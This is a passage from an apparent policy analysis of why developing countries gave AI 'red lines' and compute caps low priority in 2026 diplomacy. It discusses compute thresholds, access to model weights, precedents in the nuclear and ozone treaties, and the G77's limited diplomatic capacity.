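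Such a gift could be compatible with some caps. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order, but only 29 days to reach 10^24, the cap in the draft treaty against superintelligence. Under the draft, inspectors would therefore have to monitor each of these national computing centres.

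Access to finished models raises a harder problem. If countries used a model through its developer's servers, misuse would be easier to stop, but the developer's government could cut off their access, as happened in June 2026. If they had the model's weights, nobody could cut them off, but nobody could reliably prevent misuse either.

Developing countries also had less to bargain with in 2026 than some states had in 1968, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Sweden and West Germany could probably have built a nuclear bomb, so their promises not to build one were valuable. Few G77 members could train a frontier model. The group's members could instead offer votes in the General Assembly and a refusal to host data centres for companies trying to escape a cap.

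The ozone treaty is a more encouraging precedent. China and India stayed out until members created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries replace CFCs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries held half the seats on the fund's committee and had ten extra years to comply with the treaty.

### Resistance, low priority or too few diplomats

A government that resists prohibitions votes or argues against them. One that gives them low priority may support them when asked but works on other issues. One with too few diplomats may not attend the meetings. These cases can be hard to tell apart when nobody has put a specific ban to a vote.

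Developing countries' record on weapons is strong evidence that they do not oppose prohibitions in general. Most vote for resolutions on autonomous weapons, and some also took the lead. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and asked for a binding treaty, and West African states did the same in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Latin American governments had agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their own region in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, however, voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

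This evidence is limited because a weapons ban mostly restrains stronger armies, while a cap on AI would restrict something these governments want to buy. They would be most likely to resist a rule requiring operators to be able to shut a system down at any time, because it could prevent companies from publishing model weights. The South Centre wants states to promote open-source AI, and WAICO has similar plans.

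The record best fits the explanation that red lines were a low priority for developing countries. At the UN in New York and Geneva, the G77 supported safeguards in general terms and did not argue against red lines, but it spoke mostly about money, skills and technology.

Limited diplomatic capacity made this worse. In April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 UN members sent none. The G7 summit, the Dialogue, two other UN technology meetings and the Shanghai conference all took place within about six weeks. A foreign ministry with one official for digital policy could not have followed them all. According to the Global Network Initiative, a speaker at a discussion with the Dialogue's chairs hoped that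 capacity-building would keep developing countries from being "overwhelmed by a fragmented landscape".

Small ministries managed to take part in the campaign on autonomous weapons, where regional groups could agree on a position in advance and campaigners had spent years explaining the subject. They had no comparable help with AI in general.

If the G77 had treated one narrow red line as urgent, it could have opened negotiations in the General Assembly without American consent, as supporters of the nuclear weapons ban did in 2016. Its development priorities therefore help explain why there was no negotiating mandate. They explain much less about why there was no cap on training, because the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest machines and could have agreed on a cap between themselves.
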